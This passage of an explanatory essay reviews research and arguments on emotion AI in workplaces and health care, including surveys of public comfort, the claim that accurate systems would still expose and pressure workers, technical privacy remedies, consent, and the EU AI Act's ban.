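The workplace survey also seems to have produced more than one paper. In *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare*, Roemmich, Corvite and colleagues analyzed written answers from 395 US adults, the same number as in the workplace paper, about how emotion AI might affect them as patients. The subtitle calls the technology "potentially unjust and techno-solutionist", where "techno-solutionist" means treating social problems as if technology could solve them. If these are the same 395 people, the two papers show that their concerns extend to a second setting, but not that a second group shares them.

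A vignette study by Roemmich and Andalibi covers both settings and again uses 14 purposes and two kinds of data. Its vignettes assume that people have consented and that their information will stay confidential. This makes it easier to compare purposes, but the results may not apply to workplaces where employees can't easily say no. A participant in the workplace survey wrote that consent at work is "largely illusory".

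In 2025 Andalibi and Alexis Shore Ingber, a research fellow at Michigan, published a survey of nearly 600 people in the United States. It covered 11 settings, including health care, workplaces, job interviews, schools, border control, cars and children's toys. According to UMSI News' *Feeling unheard* (2025), people's comfort with emotion AI was low in all of them, though highest in health care. People were somewhat more comfortable with software that detects happiness or surprise than with software that detects other emotions.

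The results for different groups are less clear. UMSI News reports that minorities and people with disabilities were significantly less comfortable. But it also reports that people of color were generally more comfortable than white people, except in settings such as public spaces and job interviews. These results don't justify assuming that every marginalized group is more opposed to emotion AI.

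Ingber said that emotion AI raises serious privacy concerns even if its inferences are inaccurate, and that people's discomfort demonstrates this. The survey shows that the discomfort extends beyond workplaces. But a low comfort rating doesn't show why someone is uncomfortable. One person may dislike emotion AI in a job interview because it could mistake nervousness for dishonesty, and another because it could correctly detect how badly they need the job.

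## The argument that better accuracy would leave harms in place

Developers often answer criticism of emotion AI by trying to make it more accurate. *From Regulation to Support* (2025), a review of research on technology that intervenes in people's emotions, observes that this focus often overlooks users' concerns about invasiveness and control. Corvite and colleagues ask what would happen if the developers succeeded. Their argument takes up less than a page and has four steps:

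1. Suppose that developers one day make emotion AI accurate and unbiased.
2. Some of the harms it does at work do not come from errors or bias. They include lost privacy, pressure to conform, reduced well-being and more power for employers.
3. Removing errors does not remove harms that errors do not cause, and it may make some of them worse.
4. Some harms would therefore remain, and some might grow.

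The conclusion follows from the premises, of which the second is the most open to dispute. Corvite and colleagues support it with their survey, which records what people fear rather than what has happened to them. But part of the premise needs little evidence, because an employer who can see how workers feel knows something the workers could once keep to themselves.

Corvite and colleagues cautiously say that the harms "may be" inescapable, and they leave open whether any employer could defend using emotion AI.

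### A firm that screens 1,000 workers

Greater accuracy can reduce one harm and increase another. In an example with invented numbers, a firm uses emotion AI to look for distress among 1,000 workers, 100 of whom are distressed. The software's sensitivity is the share of distressed workers it flags, and its specificity is the share of the other workers it does not flag.

| | 70% sensitivity and specificity | 95% sensitivity and specificity |
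|---|---|---|
| Distressed workers flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Distressed workers missed | 30 | 5 |
| Other workers wrongly flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are right | 21% | 68% |

The better software wrongly flags 225 fewer workers and correctly flags 25 more. If both kinds of flag harm a worker equally, the improvement reduces total harm to the workforce. Total harm would rise only if a correct flag were more than nine times as harmful as a wrong one (225 / 25 = 9).

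This assumes that the firm treats flags the same way in both cases, which it may not. Only about one in five of the weaker software's flags is right, so a distressed worker can plausibly say that the software made a mistake, and a sensible manager might ignore it altogether. About two in three of the better software's flags are right, so managers have more reason to act on them and workers find them harder to deny. If the firm ignored the weaker software but acts on the better one, 140 workers face consequences that nobody faced before.

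### Which harms shrink, persist or grow

More accurate systems would misread people less often, which would be a real gain. In 19 of the 86 patent applications that Boyd and Andalibi read, the inventors expected employers to use the system's output to evaluate workers' performance. One system could alert the police if it detected a mood such as "riotous" or "murderous". Only six applications included a measure of confidence or probability in the system's reports. Boyd and Andalibi point out that even estimates made with 97% confidence would be wrong three times in a hundred, which could mean thousands of false estimates a day in a large company.

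Employers would keep their added power even if the software were accurate. Some patent applicants propose sending calls from angry customers to the agents who handle them best. Even if the software identified those agents perfectly, they would still get more angry callers, which Boyd and Andalibi warn could lead to burnout. Patent applications describe what inventors hope to sell, though, and do not show that any employer does this.

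Pressure to conform is harder to classify as a harm of accuracy or of error. Corvite and colleagues suggest that accuracy could increase emotional labor, while Boyd and Andalibi argue that errors increase it, because workers have to satisfy both the people around them and software that classifies their emotions differently. Both can be right, depending on the worker. An autistic worker whom the software keeps labeling as angry has to work at looking friendly, and better software would spare them that effort. A worker who really is angry has to hide it, which gets harder as the software improves.

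Boyd and Andalibi distinguish surface acting, which changes only a person's expression, from deep acting, which tries to change the feeling itself. If software could detect the feeling behind a worker's expression, workers would be left with deep acting. Their employer's demands would then cover their feelings as well as their expressions.

Exposure is the harm most likely to grow as accuracy improves. Boyd and Andalibi imagine an employee who is annoyed with a supervisor but hides it well and does the job. Software that reveals the annoyance damages their relationship, and the supervisor may be unable to fix the cause. Accurate software could also reveal symptoms of medical conditions that the law allows workers to keep private. *Unlocking the Emotional World of Visual Media* (2023), a technical overview of the field, also warns that once recognition is highly accurate, "our emotions will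 not be private anymore".

### Amplification theory

In the screening example, the firm could offer counseling to the 95 workers it correctly flags, or it could pass them over for promotion. Corvite and colleagues expect the worse outcome. They base their explanation on a theory from the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama, who describes technology as a tool that "multiplies human capacity in the direction of human intent".

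On this view, the effect of emotion AI on workers' well-being depends on their employer's existing intentions, which the software cannot improve. A firm could use it to find more staff to help or more reasons to dismiss people. Corvite and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that corporations generally care too little about their workers' well-being, and conclude that emotion AI could amplify existing injustices.

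The theory makes their argument conditional, because it predicts benefits wherever employers have good intentions and the means to act on them. A survey of workers' fears cannot show how many employers have both. Rules also matter. If a union agreement sent the results only to an independent doctor, the firm would have much less power for the technology to amplify. But workers often cannot tell what their employer intends, and a new manager with different intentions could inherit the old records.

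### What technical remedies protect

Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed 62 papers, published between 2019 and 2024, in which researchers propose technical solutions to emotion AI's privacy problems. In 39 of the papers, those researchers describe the input data, such as recordings of faces or voices, as sensitive. They consider the nature of the output, which is the inference about what someone feels, in only six.

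In federated learning, one of the most common methods, developers train a model across many people's devices, so the raw recordings never have to go to a central server. This makes the recordings harder for a hacker to steal, but if the firm in the example used federated learning, managers would still receive the names of the 95 distressed workers. About a third of the papers treat privacy as data security in this way, and 13 treat it as an obstacle to collecting enough data.

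Two of the papers take the opposite approach and try to prevent emotion recognition. In one, the researchers add noise to speech so that software cannot infer the speaker's emotions from it. In the other, they alter images of faces to hide brief, involuntary expressions. These methods do address exposure, because they stop the inference.

Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that technical methods can solve some privacy problems but leave important ones in place. The evidence supports this for the methods they reviewed. It is weaker evidence about developers' attitudes in general, because the review included only papers with a technical solution and so left out anyone who proposed only legal or organizational protections.

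### Prégent's argument from everyday life

Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), which doesn't cite Andalibi's work. Prégent imagines systems that combine many signals, adjust to each person and culture, and reliably infer feelings in real time. Prégent argues that such systems would harm ordinary relationships, even between people with equal power.

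Prégent starts from the idea that people use expressions to do things as well as to reveal feelings. Someone can sincerely apologize while still irritated, because the apology commits them to repairing the relationship before their feelings have changed. A nurse can calm a patient while feeling worried, and a teacher can hide frustration to avoid discouraging a student. These acts depend on other people being unable to see everything a person feels. If a device showed the patient that the nurse was worried, the reassurance might fail even though the device was right.

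One objection is that people would adapt, as they have to other changes in privacy. Prégent replies that new customs would not serve the same purpose. If people judged apologies by detected guilt, nobody could take responsibility first and come to feel guilty later.

This reply seems too strong. Patients already know that nurses sometimes hide their worries, yet they can still find reassurance helpful. Some of these practices might survive more transparency than Prégent expects, especially if people learned not to treat the device as the final authority on what someone means. The argument is a thought experiment that no one can yet test on a system this accurate.

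Prégent also argues that such a system is compatible with Barrett's criticism of basic emotion theory, because the system needs only enough regularity to infer broad categories from many signals in context, not a fixed signature for each emotion. This makes the system conceivable, but it is not evidence that anyone can build it.

Prégent goes further than Andalibi in one of the propositions accompanying the doctoral thesis *Emotional privacy* (2026), claiming that the ethical risks come primarily from the technology's potential future accuracy, not from its current inaccuracies. That is hard to accept for people whom today's software misjudges. Andalibi and her co-authors treat the risks from accuracy and inaccuracy as serious.

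### The case for consensual and medical uses

Even if some harms would persist, the benefits might still outweigh them. An accurate HIV test can also expose someone to discrimination, and the usual response has been to keep the test and protect patients through confidentiality and the law. Patients can usually choose whether to take the test, and the result goes to a doctor, not a manager. Emotion AI might be acceptable under similar conditions.

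Some of the people who build emotion AI want to develop it with protections like these. In the panel proposal by Andalibi and colleagues, Rosalind Picard says that some current uses worry her so much that she is holding back on some of her own work. She asks how the field could go forward with safeguards for people. Daniel McDuff works on sensing technology for health and well-being. Jonathan Gratch studies whether software can predict when a conversation is turning into a conflict, and whether automated tutors can teach people to manage conflict. The proposal describes these positions only briefly and gives no evidence that the applications work.

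*Foundation of Affective Computing and Interaction* (2025) makes the medical case more directly, suggesting that software could help clinicians notice depression earlier from a patient's voice or face, and help autistic children practice recognizing and expressing emotions. If the 1,000 people in the screening example were patients who had agreed to a test, the more accurate software would miss 5 distressed people instead of 30. The 95 it found could get help, whereas at work being found would expose them.

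Chowdhary and colleagues report that *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) recommends transparency, consent, ethical data sharing and data ownership as safeguards. McDuff and Picard helped write 12 guidelines in 2021, which include informed consent and ways to limit the harm from errors. Boyd and Andalibi found that patent applicants frequently ignored such guidelines, for example by treating the software's estimates as the truth.

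Part of Andalibi's answer, in her Interactions article, is that consent does not reliably protect people. She writes that it is still unclear how people could meaningfully consent to emotion AI. This objection is strongest at work, where someone who refuses may lose their job, and weaker for an adult who buys an app to track their own moods and can delete it at any time.

She also doubts that emotion AI is the right solution to the problems its developers describe. She and her colleagues interviewed 14 job seekers who had experience with emotion AI in job interviews. The only thing the job seekers appreciated was being able to interview remotely and at a time that suited them, which does not require AI. She argues that worker well-being has deeper causes that software does not address.

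Andalibi warns that patients could have less influence over their own treatment, even if the software were meant to remove doctors' biases. This could happen if a doctor trusted the software's assessment over the patient's account. The risk is a reason to test medical systems carefully and to let patients refuse them. But without evidence of how often this happens, it does not show that every medical use would do more harm than good.

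Andalibi's recommendations for the United States go beyond consent. She wants the law to treat data about emotions as sensitive, including inferences and data that does not identify anyone. She also wants privacy over emotions to become a civil right, building on the legal scholar Danielle Citron's work on intimate privacy. She suggests that the patent office require evidence of how and on whom inventors have tested their systems. The patent proposal would do the most to address the misreading of emotions, while the other two address their exposure.

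### Whether software that does not work can violate emotional privacy

Andalibi and her co-authors say both that emotion AI might not measure emotions and that it violates emotional privacy. These claims can seem to conflict, since an employer who labeled workers "distressed" by tossing a coin would learn nothing about how they felt.

Chowdhary and colleagues think that trying to expose people's inner feelings violates their privacy, even if the results may be inaccurate. They appeal to Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 article on the right to privacy mentions emotions 12 times. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American research and advocacy group, similarly says in its *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) that harms to privacy and autonomy exist whether or not the product works.

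The best defense of this view is that people are watched and judged whether or not the system is accurate. A camera records them, a label for their emotion goes into a file, and a manager may act on it. EPIC describes an "aggression detector" for schools that reacted to cheering, loud laughter and coughing. It revealed little about whether a student was aggressive, but it could still lead a security officer to confront one.

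These harms are real, but they differ in kind. Recording someone without good reason is an intrusion, and giving them a false label is closer to defamation. Roemmich and colleagues see a need to recognize and define a right to emotional privacy. If that right covered failed attempts to infer emotions, software that doesn't work could violate it, though it still couldn't reveal a secret.

A system may reveal some people's feelings and misjudge others'. The weaker software in the example flags 340 workers, 70 of whom are distressed. A random selection of 340 would include about 34 distressed workers, so the software does reveal something, but it misjudges the other 270 people it flags. Critics can consistently object to both effects, as long as they do not claim both that the software is worthless and that it reliably exposes what people feel.

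### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. Its explanatory text gives two reasons. The first is that these systems have limited reliability, lack specificity and generalize poorly, wording that closely follows Barrett and colleagues' review. The second is that employers and schools have power over workers and students, who could be treated unfairly as a result. If emotion AI became accurate, the first reason would no longer apply but the second still would, much as Corvite and colleagues argue.

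The Act allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which employers could exploit by describing ordinary monitoring as a safety measure. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly and says they do not cover general monitoring of stress at work. The firm in the screening example therefore could not avoid the ban simply by saying it cared about its workers' health.

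The ban also covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices. An employer can still analyze the emotions in workers' written messages without breaking it, although other laws may apply. This is a large gap, because text was the most common input in the patent applications, appearing in 40 of the 86. Boyd and Andalibi warned in 2023 that if critics concentrated on faces, companies could switch to other sensitive data. An accurate reading of someone's emails could expose their feelings just as well as a reading of their face.

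Andalibi wants American lawmakers to follow the EU and also cover other high-stakes settings, including health care. EPIC wants a ban in all settings, partly on the grounds that the technology does not work. That part of its case would weaken if the technology improved.

Andalibi's article dates the ban to August 1, 2024, when the Act as a whole entered into force, but the ban has applied only since February 2, 2025. Outside work and education, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk, which places extra duties on the companies that make and use it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.
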